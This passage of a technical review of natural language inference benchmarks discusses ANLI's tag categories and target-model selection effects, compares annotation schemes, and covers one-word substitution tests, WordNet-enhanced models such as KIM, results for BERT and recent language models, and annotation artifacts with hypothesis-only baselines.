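Numerical was the easiest type for all five models, but no model's scores differed by more than 0.08 between types. The published text calls Tricky the hardest type for all models, but in the pooled results it has the lowest of the five scores for only three of the eight models, and ALBERT is the only newer model among those three. Reference is lowest for three of the newer models. The preprint, which tested a different set of models, named Reference as the hardest. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly show which broad type is hardest.

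The finer tags are more informative. Outside facts, coreference, negation and changes of word order each appear in roughly a tenth or more of the pairs, but were still difficult for the models. Williams and colleagues argue that the training data must have included many such items, so rarity is unlikely to explain the difficulty. The models also did poorly on rarer tags, such as counting and idioms, but those failures could reflect a lack of examples.

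### How the target model shapes the scores

For each round, ANLI's development set includes only pairs that fooled the target model, the model the writers were trying to beat. This selection affects every tag. The next table shows scores on Numerical pairs for the three target models and for ALBERT, which was never a target.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | **0.10** | 0.29 | 0.34 |
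| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | 0.68 | **0.19** | 0.29 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | 0.72 | 0.50 | **0.20** |
| ALBERT | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Each target does worst in its own round, and the same is true of the other four types. BERT's 0.10 doesn't show that it was bad with numbers overall, because only hypotheses it got wrong could enter the dataset. If the writers had tried a thousand numerical hypotheses and BERT had got 900 right, only the other 100 could have been included.

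The selection also affects the scores of models that were never targets. Suppose writers try 100 numerical hypotheses, the target gets 40 wrong, and those 40 become the test. Two other models would each get 60 of the original 100 right. The first makes much the same mistakes as the target and misses 30 of the 40, so it scores 25%. The second makes different mistakes and misses only 16, so it scores 60%. The second looks far better on the test, although the two are equally accurate on the original 100.

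ANLI's results show signs of this. In round 3, where the target was a group of RoBERTa models, the newer RoBERTa-Large scored lowest of the five newer models on every broad type. Its predictions also correlated most strongly with the target's, at 0.66, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the other four. In round 1, where the target was BERT, RoBERTa-Large did about as well as the others, which suggests that its low scores in round 3 were not due to a general weakness.

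A tag's frequency also depends on the target model, since its share of the dataset is roughly proportional to how often writers tried that category multiplied by how often the target model mislabeled it. Williams and colleagues suggest that Numerical pairs became rarer partly because later targets had trained on the numerical pairs from earlier rounds.

That may be true, but the change of source texts probably mattered more. Rounds 1 and 2 both used Wikipedia, and the Numerical share fell by only 2.3 points between them, which could be chance with about a thousand pairs in each round. The large drop came in round 3, which added other kinds of text. Numerical tags appear in 39.7% of the Wikipedia pairs but only 17.2% of the news pairs and 3.5% of the fiction pairs. The rise in Basic pairs is better evidence of a real shift in what the models got wrong, because their share had already risen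 ten points by round 2, before the new texts came in.

Results on negation show how much the selection of examples can matter. BERT and RoBERTa did well on negation in TaxiNLI, but it was one of the hard tags in ANLI. The MultiNLI baselines suggested that a model can do well on that dataset's negation pairs by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. ANLI's writers could beat such a model by writing negated hypotheses that were true. A model that handles negation the same way in both datasets can therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

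### Where each scheme puts the same relation

The three schemes also divide knowledge differently. This table shows where each one puts equivalence, hypernymy, mutual exclusion and world knowledge. Some placements are inferences from the schemes' definitions and examples, since none has exactly these four categories.

| Relation | GLUE diagnostic set | TaxiNLI | ANLI tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Lexical entailment; named entities for alternative names | Lexical | Basic: similar words or phrases |
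| Hypernymy | Lexical entailment, often with a logic tag for the context | Lexical or taxonomic | Basic: word relations; sometimes Reasoning: containment |
| Mutual exclusion | Lexical entailment; morphological negation for pairs like "agree" and "disagree" | Taxonomic, lexical or negation | Basic: dissimilar words |
| World knowledge | World knowledge; common sense | World; also causal, spatial and temporal | Reasoning: facts, plausibility and containment |

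GLUE puts three of the four relations under one tag, lexical entailment. GLUE's examples are that "dog" entails "animal" and "dog" contradicts "cat". A score for that tag therefore can't show whether a model is good at hypernyms but bad at exclusion.

GLUE labels each sentence pair in both directions, which makes it possible to distinguish different relations between the sentences. If each sentence entails the other, they are equivalent. If the label is entailment in one direction and neutral in the other, one sentence is more specific. If the label is contradiction in both directions, the sentences exclude each other. Working out how the differing words are related also requires accounting for their context. For example, GLUE pairs a report that a meeting time "has not been set" with one that it "has not been considered". The second entails the first, but not the reverse. Because "not" reverses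 entailment, "set" must entail "considered".

The differences also make counts hard to compare. Knowledge accounts for 6% of TaxiNLI's pairs, about 26% of GLUE's items and, if Reasoning is the nearest match, about 60% of ANLI's pairs. GLUE's figure depends on what its writers chose to include. TaxiNLI counts causal and spatial reasoning as logic, which lowers its share of knowledge, while ANLI's Reasoning category includes judgments of plausibility, which raises its share. The datasets may still differ in how much knowledge they require, but these percentages can't establish that.

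AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed such test sets and found no shared names for categories and no standard list of phenomena to cover. They compared FraCaS, Bentivogli and colleagues' RTE-5 sample, GLUE, an Arabic set called ALUE, and a Chinese one called CLUE. Ellipsis, for example, is a main category in FraCaS but falls under predicate-argument structure in GLUE. ALUE, with 1,147 pairs, largely follows GLUE but moves "all" and "some" into a main category of their own. CLUE has nine categories and no subcategories.

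AL Jallad and colleagues want language experts to build a common hierarchy, similar to the ISO standards in industry. This would be useful because people use the same terms differently. For example, AL Jallad and colleagues call the step from "I have a cat" to "I have a pet" inductive, but most logicians would call it deductive because the conclusion can't be false if the premise is true.

A standard list of categories would make results easier to combine, but agreeing on names would not be enough. In their preprint, Williams and colleagues try to match ANLI's tags to earlier schemes and often find no one-to-one match. LoBue and Yates's arithmetic category corresponds to two ANLI tags, one for numbers and one for facts. Conversely, ANLI's single tag for assuming that a list is complete combines LoBue and Yates's mutual exclusivity, omniscience and functionality. Two people can also choose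 different categories from the same list, as they did for the pair about New York and Texas. A standard would need worked examples and rules for such cases, and perhaps a way to record more than one answer.

### Results for language models

Later studies have tested language models on some of the same phenomena, though often with different items. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) examined phrases like "He realized that", which imply that what follows is true, and phrases like "I feel that", which do not, a distinction close to GLUE's factivity category. ChatGPT had trouble telling the two apart. With ordinary prompts it treated both as signs of entailment, and when asked to reason step by step it treated both as signs against it. GPT-4 did better but still much worse than people, though both models are now several generations old.

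Logic items have become much easier for good models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, which are short arguments built from words such as "all", "some" and "no". Six models judged more than 95% correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%. Five scored below 70%, including the small Llama 3.2 1B at 51.9%. With scores this far apart, a general claim that language models can or can't do logic would be misleading.

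The best of these models scored near chance when the study graded them on whether conclusions were believable. The study presents this as a weakness in judging plausibility, but it also explains that the models were judging validity regardless of content. A model that correctly accepts a valid argument with an absurd conclusion loses points on believability, so the low scores are weak evidence about the models' world knowledge.

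*Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses GLUE's diagnostic items to see which linguistic categories language models handle better or worse when they receive help with gaps in their knowledge. It follows GLUE's advice by comparing results on the same items. But it merges neutral and contradiction into one label, leaving 460 entailments and 644 other items, so always answering "not entailment" would score 58%.

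The GLUE paper suggests merging contradiction and neutral into one label for anyone who wants to avoid disputes about whether two sentences describe the same event. With only two labels, however, the categories no longer test whether a model can distinguish descriptions that exclude each other from those that are merely compatible, since neither relation gives entailment.

Another problem with using ANLI to test current models is that its pairs have been public since 2019. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) cites studies that found some of them in language models' training data. The paper argues that this overlap doesn't necessarily invalidate the test, because the difficult labels had not leaked, but concedes that contamination is possible.

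Some labels have also gone out of date. The hypothesis that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old was an entailment in 2019. In 2026 the two films with that title are 48 and 22, so a model that knows the current year and subtracts correctly should answer "contradiction", but this will be scored as wrong because the label is still "entailment".

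## Tests that change one word, and models given a dictionary of word relations

A one-word test isolates a single relation between premise and hypothesis. Researchers copy the premise, replace one word, and check whether the model's label changes to match the relation between the old and new words. An invented example of a premise is "A woman is playing a violin in the park".

| Replacement for "violin" | Relation | Correct label |
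|---|---|---|
| fiddle | Equivalence | Entailment |
| instrument | Hypernymy | Entailment |
| trumpet | Mutual exclusion | Contradiction |

All three hypotheses differ from the premise by one word. A model that judges by word overlap will probably answer "entailment" each time, which is correct for "fiddle" and "instrument", so only "trumpet" would reveal the model's reliance on overlap. Swapping the premise and hypothesis in the "instrument" pair is another useful check, because the label should change to neutral. These labels hold for simple sentences like the premise here, but adding "not" to both sentences would change some of them.

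### A test made from SNLI's own sentences

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, applied this design to premises from SNLI's training set. They took replacement words from websites for English learners and added antonyms from WordNet. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, with a median of about 150 examples per word. To remove nonsense such as "Michael Syria", which results from replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in "Michael Jordan", they discarded hypotheses in which the new word formed a two-word sequence that is rare in Wikipedia.

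Three crowd workers checked each pair by answering simple questions, such as whether the two sentences describe the same event. The final test has 8,193 pairs. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI, but three neural models trained on SNLI were much less accurate on the new pairs than on SNLI.

| Model | SNLI test set | Substitution test | Fall in points | Substitution test after also training on MultiNLI |
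|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 32.8 | 65.8% |
| Residual encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 23.8 | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 22.3 | 74.9% |

A simple rule with no training scored 85.8%. It looks up the two words in WordNet and labels the pair "entailment" for a synonym or hypernym, "neutral" for a hyponym, and "contradiction" for antonyms or words that share a close hypernym. But 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions, 982 are entailments and only 47 are neutral, so always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%. The neural models' low scores are still informative, because these models labeled pairs as entailments when changing one word had made them contradictions.

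The next table gives accuracy in each of the 14 categories. KIM is a version of ESIM that receives word relations from WordNet.

| Category | Pairs | Example | Decomposable attention | Residual encoder | ESIM | WordNet rule | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 1,147 | loves, dislikes | 41.6% | 58.2% | 70.4% | 95.5% | 86.5% |
| Synonyms | 894 | happy, joyful | 97.5% | 86.1% | 99.7% | 70.5% | 92.1% |
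| Cardinal numbers | 759 | five, seven | 53.5% | 53.1% | 75.5% | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| Nationalities | 755 | Greek, Italian | 37.5% | 70.9% | 35.9% | 78.5% | 73.5% |
| Drinks | 731 | lemonade, beer | 52.9% | 52.0% | 63.7% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| Antonyms from WordNet | 706 | sitting, standing | 55.1% | 67.9% | 74.6% | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Colors | 699 | red, blue | 85.0% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Ordinal numbers | 663 | fifth, 16th | 2.1% | 5.4% | 21.0% | 40.7% | 56.6% |
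| Countries | 613 | Mexico, Peru | 15.2% | 66.2% | 25.4% | 100.0% | 70.8% |
| Rooms | 595 | kitchen, bathroom | 59.2% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 89.9% | 77.6% |
| Materials | 397 | stone, glass | 65.2% | 79.9% | 89.7% | 75.3% | 98.7% |
| Vegetables | 109 | tomato, potato | 43.1% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 86.2% | 79.8% |
| Instruments | 65 | harmonica, harp | 96.9% | 96.9% | 90.8% | 67.7% | 96.9% |
| Planets | 60 | Mars, Venus | 31.7% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 100.0% | 5.0% |

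Synonyms is the only category made up mainly of entailments, and ESIM labeled nearly all of its examples correctly. Glockner and colleagues attribute this accuracy to word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, which seems right given how often the models also answered "entailment" for contradictions.

The test has no category for hypernyms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) checked the 982 entailments by hand in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* and found that only 32 were not paraphrases. The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about how models handle exclusion, but very little about how they handle hypernymy.

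Some of the exclusion labels are doubtful too. One premise describes a woman at a market surrounded by "onions, eggs, tomatoes, beans, and many other things". One pair replaces "tomatoes" with "carrots" and another replaces it with "pumpkins", but one of these pairs is labeled neutral and the other contradiction. Neutral is the better label for both, since the "many other things" could include either vegetable.

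### Antonyms in MultiNLI sentences

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) begins with 100 errors that a strong model made on MultiNLI. Five involved antonyms and 12 required real-world knowledge. In one antonym error, the model predicted that the premise "Have her show it" entailed that the speaker had told her to hide it.

A program generated a larger antonym test from the sentences in MultiNLI's development set. It estimated the sense of each noun and adjective, then replaced one of these words with an antonym from WordNet. This produced 1,561 pairs in the genres that the training data cover and 1,734 in other genres, all labeled contradiction.

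Six models that scored between 63.5% and 74.2% on ordinary MultiNLI items scored between 6.3% and 36.4% on the antonym pairs from familiar genres. On average, 86% of their errors were "entailment" answers. A perfect score isn't a sensible target, because a majority of annotators agreed with the contradiction label for only 86 of 100 sampled pairs. The program that swapped in antonyms could, for example, turn "They can change the tone of people's voice yes" into the same sentence ending in "no".

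Naik and colleagues then compared easy antonym pairs, which their best and worst models both got right, with hard pairs, which both got wrong. About 90% of the easy pairs appeared in contradictions in the training data, versus 57% of the hard pairs. They conclude that models learn antonyms they have seen and generalize poorly to others. But most of the hard pairs had also appeared in training contradictions, so seeing a pair was often not enough to learn it.

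### Giving a model the missing relations

If models fail because they don't know how two words are related, supplying the relation should help. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, tested this by extending ESIM into KIM, the Knowledge-based Inference Model. For each premise word i and hypothesis word j, KIM receives a list rᵢⱼ of five numbers from WordNet:

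- Synonymy and antonymy are each 1 if the relation holds and 0 otherwise.
- Hypernymy is 1 − n/8, where n is the number of steps up from one word to the other. It is 0.875 from "dog" to "canid" and 0.75 from "dog" to "carnivore". Hyponymy is the same in reverse.
- Co-hyponymy is 1 if the words share a hypernym but are not synonyms, as with "dog" and "wolf".

Co-hyponymy is an imperfect substitute for mutual exclusion, which WordNet doesn't record directly. For example, "singer" and "guitarist" can share the hypernym "musician" and still describe one person. KIM learns from the training labels how much weight to give each relation, rather than applying a fixed rule that co-hyponyms contradict each other. It uses the five numbers in three places.

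1. *Alignment.* ESIM matches each word with the most relevant words in the other sentence, using a score aᵢ·bⱼ that compares their vectors. KIM adds a bonus λ to this score if WordNet links the words in any of the five ways.
2. *Comparison.* When KIM compares a word with its matches, it also takes the five numbers into account, so it can tell an antonym from a synonym.
3. *Combination.* When KIM merges the comparisons into one judgment, it can give more weight to related words.

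In one SNLI item, a person stands in a wheat field in the premise and in a corn field in the hypothesis. ESIM labeled the pair "entailment", while KIM, which had "wheat" and "corn" marked as co-hyponyms, correctly labeled it "contradiction".

| Test | ESIM | KIM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.0% | 88.6% | 0.6 |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 76.8% | 77.2% | 0.4 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 75.8% | 76.4% | 0.6 |
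| Substitution test | 65.6% | 83.5% | 17.9 |
| SNLI, training on about 4,000 items | 62.4% | 72.6% | 10.2 |

WordNet barely helps on SNLI when models train on all the data, presumably because the word pairs that matter in the test set also appear in the training set. With only about 4,000 training items, many of those pairs are missing, and adding WordNet raises accuracy by ten points. The substitution test shows that even models trained on the full set fail to learn relations between words that appear in it but are seldom contrasted with each other.

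The test's many contradictions could exaggerate KIM's gain, since any model that answers "contradiction" more often will score higher. With KIM, accuracy on synonyms did fall from 99.7% to 92.1%. But that is a loss of about 68 pairs, compared with a net gain of nearly 1,500 on the whole test, so a general shift toward "contradiction" can't explain most of the improvement.

With the small training set, WordNet also helped most in the comparison step. Using it only for comparison raised accuracy to 70.3%, only for alignment to 66.6%, and only for combination to 63.4%. The alignment bonus records only that two words are related, while the comparison step records how, so knowing the kind of relation seems to help more than knowing only that one exists. Adding ten more WordNet relations did not raise accuracy further.

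How a model receives the knowledge also matters. In *On the Effective Use of Pretraining for Natural Language Inference*, Cases, Luong and Potts (2017) used WordNet to adjust the word vectors themselves before training. On a large inference dataset, the adjusted vectors did worse than ordinary ones.

### Learning the relations from ordinary text

BERT and OpenAI's first GPT model had no dictionary but had learned from large amounts of unlabeled text before training on SNLI. Li and colleagues compared them with KIM on the substitution test and reported results separately for each label, which avoids the problem of the many contradictions. The last column is the plain average of the other two.

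| Model | Entailments correct | Contradictions correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| ESIM | 99.4% | 46.6% | 73% |
| GPT | 84.9% | 72.6% | 79% |
| KIM | 97.3% | 79.0% | 88% |
| BERT | 98.0% | 93.0% | 96% |

From these figures, ESIM's overall accuracy is about 53%, well below the 65.6% that Glockner and colleagues measured for the same design. Small gaps between models on this test are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. BERT's lead is large enough to take seriously, and its overall accuracy is about 93%, close to the human estimate.

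BERT also did well on the 32 entailments that were not paraphrases. Swapping the two sentences in these pairs should remove the entailment. When Li and colleagues swapped them, BERT stopped predicting "entailment" for nearly all the pairs, while ESIM stopped for only about a quarter. But BERT labeled only 26% of the test's 47 neutral pairs correctly, so it may have detected that an entailment was gone but not that the descriptions were still compatible.

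On the antonym stress test, BERT scored 56%, KIM 49%, ESIM 32% and GPT 30% in familiar genres. Li and colleagues argue that BERT and KIM complement each other, because at least one of them was right on 65% of the pairs. But combining BERT with ESIM, which does not use WordNet, also raises the figure to 62%, so only about four of the nine points that KIM adds can be credited to WordNet. Individual pairs show more clearly that BERT and KIM complement each other. BERT was right about "sun-lit" and "moon-lit", which WordNet does not link, while KIM was right about "inside" and "outside", which BERT got wrong.

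Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, added a WordNet bonus to BERT's own alignment scores, with a separate part of the model for each of five relations. This version reached 94.1% on the substitution test, the same as the human estimate. BERT alone had reached about 93%, which left little room for WordNet to improve the score.

### Missing knowledge or unfamiliar items

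A model could also fail these tests because the words are rare in its training data, or because it has seldom seen two nearly identical sentences labeled "contradiction". *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) examines three possible causes of this kind: the model keeps its old answer because the new sentence looks so similar, the word pair is absent from training, or the model repeats the label that usually accompanied the pair. For instance, "sunset" and "sunrise" mostly appear together in contradictions, so a model may answer "contradiction" whenever both words appear.

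On the substitution test, ESIM's accuracy on contradictions rose steeply with the number of training contradictions that had one word of the substituted pair in the premise and the other in the hypothesis.

| Training contradictions with the same word pair | 0 | 1–4 | 5–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM accuracy | 40.2% | 70.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% | 98.5% |

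ESIM failed mostly because it had too little training on the particular word pair. The similarity of the sentences can't fully explain the errors, because the sentences are just as similar in the right-hand columns, where ESIM hardly ever fails. The individual words all occur in training, so the errors don't come from words the model had never seen. It is less clear whether ESIM's success on frequent pairs counts as knowledge of exclusion, since a model that had only memorized "red, blue, contradiction" would produce the same numbers.

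Models did worse when the original word and its replacement had similar vectors. The decomposable attention model's accuracy on contradictions fell from 46% for moderately similar words to 20% for the most similar ones. Pavlick and colleagues' classifier also had trouble telling exclusion from equivalence when it used only English text.

Supplying a relation doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, either. KIM had WordNet's listing of "north" and "south" as co-hyponyms, yet it missed the contradiction when "South Korean" became "North Korean". Li and colleagues found that its alignment had given those words too little attention.

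Extra training is another way to separate the explanations. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) briefly trained models on a few examples from a difficult test, then scored them again on both the original test and the difficult one. If scores on the difficult test recover and scores on the original test hold up, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model itself.

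The same extra training was also tried on other stress tests from the collection that includes the antonym pairs. One adds the words "and true is true" to every hypothesis, and another adds "and false is not true". Training on 100 examples closed more than 90% of ESIM's performance gap on both, so those failures came largely from unfamiliar phrasing. Extra training barely helped on misspelled words.

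However, a model can recover on a test without learning the skill the test is meant to measure. ESIM also recovered on a test of numerical reasoning after training on 100 examples, but it became worse at ordinary items. Three simple rules are enough to score over 80% on that test, partly because hypotheses with "more than" or "less than" are nearly always neutral, so ESIM probably learned those patterns instead of arithmetic. Naik and colleagues had seen something similar when they trained a simple model on many examples ending in "and false is not true". It scored 69% on examples with that ending, but only 49% when they changed the ending to "green is not red".

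Liu and colleagues point out that the antonym test can't be studied this way, because a model could pass by learning to always answer "contradiction". The substitution test has nearly the same problem, since 87% of its examples are contradictions. A fair version would need equal numbers of each label, and different word pairs for the extra training and the final test. If a model recovered only on the pairs used in the extra training, it would not have learned the relations between the other words. If it also recovered on new pairs, it had probably learned the relations before the extra training, but not that changing one word can matter.

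### Hypernymy, common sense and verbs

Other teams wrote test items for the relations that the substitution test leaves out. For *FANCY*, Rocchietti, Achena and colleagues (2022) wrote about 4,000 short pairs by hand on four topics and used them to test models trained on MultiNLI. The column for the best constant answer comes from the label counts of these pairs.

| Topic | Best constant answer | Averaged word vectors | BERT | RoBERTa |
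|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 47.5% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% |
| Common sense | 38.8% | 41.0% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Factivity | 46.5% | 45.1% | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Negation | 43.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

BERT did little better on hypernymy than a program that always answers "neutral". Much of the difficulty came from the surrounding sentence. RoBERTa was wrong on 25 of 138 pairs in ordinary contexts but on 189 of 222 in contexts that reverse hypernymy. BERT showed the same pattern on MED.

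Rocchietti and colleagues name temporal relations, preconditions and spatial relations as the hardest types of common sense, and these did produce the most errors. World knowledge had a higher error rate, though. RoBERTa missed 26 of the 60 world-knowledge pairs (43%), compared with 30% to 36% for the other three types. With so few pairs, the ranking is uncertain.

Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021) generated the 363,000 items in *LoNLI* from 363 sentence templates covering 17 skills. RoBERTa scored 68.2% on *LoNLI*, compared with 90.2% on MultiNLI. The models they tested did well on templates for synonyms, antonyms and hypernyms, but poorly on taxonomic ones, which require reasoning from a hypernym relation, such as concluding that a kind of thing has the properties of its larger class.

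Each template produced 1,000 items that differ only in details such as names and jobs, so the effective sample is much smaller than 363,000. Those details should not affect the answer, but accuracy on one template ranged from 0% for male engineers to 77% for female singers.

Verbs are harder to test by substitution because their meaning depends on context. Someone who runs a company leads it, but a computer that runs a program does not lead the program. *SherLIiC* (Schmitt and Schütze, 2019) therefore specifies the kinds of people, places or things involved in each of 3,985 possible inferences between verb phrases. Schmitt and Schütze chose pairs of phrases that often apply to the same pairs of names on the web, so that this overlap alone would not reveal whether the inference holds. Crowd workers accepted a third of the inferences as certain.

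ESIM, trained on MultiNLI, found 83% of the valid inferences, but only 39% of the inferences it accepted were valid, compared with 33% if it had accepted all of them. Existing rule collections, including PPDB, together covered only 49% of the valid inferences, so a larger dictionary would not easily have fixed this. A later study, *Language Models for Lexical Inference in Context* (2021), gives a typical error on a similar benchmark, where an inference model accepted that "Ford awarded him the medal" implies "Ford was awarded a medal". The two sentences use nearly the same words, but a different person receives the medal in each.

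### Whether the failures persist in language models

BERT had almost closed the gap on the substitution test by 2019, so today's leading models are unlikely to have serious trouble with simple exclusions. Studies from 2025 and 2026, which use related tasks instead of the original pairs, suggest that some other problems lasted longer.

One problem is that models can overlook the changed word. *Pun Unintended* (2025) replaced the key word in puns so that the joke no longer worked, and asked models whether the sentences were puns. GPT-4o (2024), the best model tested, correctly rejected between 33% and 59% of the altered sentences, depending on the replacement. All the models rejected about 80% or more of ordinary sentences that had never been puns. The study suggests that the models may have processed the altered sentences as if the original word were still there. ESIM similarly tends to treat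 a nearly unchanged sentence as if nothing had changed, although recognizing a pun is a different task from inference.

*Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found a possible sign of the same problem in the vectors that models compute for words in context. Replacing one word sometimes changed these vectors less than expected, perhaps because the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

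High scores on substitution tests can also be misleading. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models do well on inference items made by replacing words, but suggests that repeated sentence patterns and word overlap may explain part of their success.

Direct tests of word relations give mixed results. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) had 17 language models identify relations from pairs of definitions. At least 15 beat random guessing on antonyms, but fewer than half beat both of the study's baselines on hypernyms. The low scores may partly reflect the unusual format of the task, which uses definitions in many language combinations.

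*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found persistently poor results on synonyms. An inference test that changes one word could easily miss this weakness, because a model that answers "entailment" by default gets every synonym item right.

Smaller models still differ widely on simple controlled inferences. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested several models of similar size on 42,000 generated items involving negation. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 handled the task reliably, but OLMo 3 and Granite managed only parts of it. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answered "true" to nearly every item.

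## Surface cues that imitate a category

In a one-word test, the researchers decide exactly how the two sentences differ. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses made that choice, and many relied on a few quick methods. Each method leaves surface cues, which are features of the text that correlate with a label but don't justify it. A model that uses such a cue to reach the right label is taking a shortcut. Each cue also tends to occur with a particular relation between the sentences, so a model that has learned only the cue can appear to recognize the relation.

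### Four writing habits

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suspect that SNLI's instructions encouraged some of these habits. The instructions gave the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and one sample hypothesis per label: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and many neutral hypotheses add a purpose, like "to catch a stick" in the sample.

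| Writer's habit | Typical signs | Usual label | Category it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the premise, or put everyone to sleep | "nobody", "no", "sleeping" | Contradiction | Mutual exclusion |
| Replace a specific word with a vague one | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors" | Entailment | Hypernymy |
| Add a purpose, reason or detail | "because", "tall", "favorite" | Neutral | Compatibility |
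| Reuse the premise's words | High word overlap | Entailment | Equivalence |

Mentioning sleep is an easy way to contradict an SNLI premise, because the premises describe photographs of people doing things, and a sleeping person can't do most of them. Poliak and colleagues found that three of the ten most common words that signal contradiction in SNLI refer to sleep. "Cat" is another of the ten, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

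An item that contains a surface cue can still be valid. If the premise describes a woman running, "The woman is sleeping" contradicts it by mutual exclusion. But few hypotheses about sleeping have any other label, so a model can answer "contradiction" without checking what the woman in the premise is doing. It will fail only on the rare premise in which she appears to be asleep.

A model has to see both sentences to use word overlap as a cue. In SNLI, Lai and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.59 for entailments, 0.41 for neutral items and 0.33 for contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Some workers evidently wrote a true sentence by deleting part of the caption, which also makes length a cue. About 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while half of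 all hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose a dataset has 9,000 hypotheses, 3,000 for each label, and "sleeping" occurs in 100 of them. Of those 100, 80 are contradictions and 8 are entailments. For contradiction, p(word, label) is 80/9,000, p(word) is 100/9,000 and p(label) is 1/3. The ratio is 2.4, so the PMI is 1.26. For entailment, the ratio is 0.24 and the PMI is −2.06, so the word and the label occur together less often than chance would predict. A PMI of 0 would mean no association.

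Rare words can have a high PMI by chance. If "snorkel" occurs in five hypotheses and all five happen to be contradictions, its PMI is 1.58, higher than that of "sleeping", though it could help a model on only five items. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. "Sleeping" then has 180 contradictions out of 400 and a PMI of 0.43, while "snorkel" has 105 out of 305 and a PMI of 0.05.

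The real associations in SNLI are just as strong as the invented one. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted pairs of adjacent words in SNLI's training hypotheses. Hypotheses containing "is sleeping" are labeled contradiction 86% of the time, and those containing "a cat" 85%. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. But no single word covers much of the data. Of the five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction in SNLI, the most common appears in only 3.2% of contradictions. Researchers need a model that can use all of the cues to judge how much they matter together.

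### Predicting the label without the premise

In 2018, two teams published results for hypothesis-only classifiers, which are not given the premise. Gururangan and colleagues used a simple program based only on which words and word pairs occur, and Poliak and colleagues used a neural network.

| Dataset | Always the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
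| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| SICK | 56.9% | not tested | 56.9% |

Gururangan and colleagues say that cues are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI correctly, but fewer items than that contain a decisive cue, because the classifier also gets some right by chance. Suppose cues determine the label for a share k of the items, and the classifier gets a third of the rest right by chance. Then k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.67, which makes k about one half. The same calculation gives about 31% for MultiNLI. Both shares are still large for datasets used to measure understanding.

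Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that read only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and it beat the most common label on six. The cues it learned did not all come from writers' habits. In FN+, a program had replaced words, and the classifier seems to have learned that ungrammatical hypotheses are usually not entailed. In SPR, the hypotheses state properties of things in the premise, such as "Experts were sentient". Anyone who knows what experts are can answer that item correctly without the premise. The classifier scored 86.6% on SPR, while the best published result for a system that read the premise was 80.6%. Answering such items takes knowledge about the world, but a correct answer isn't evidence that a model can connect a hypothesis to a premise.

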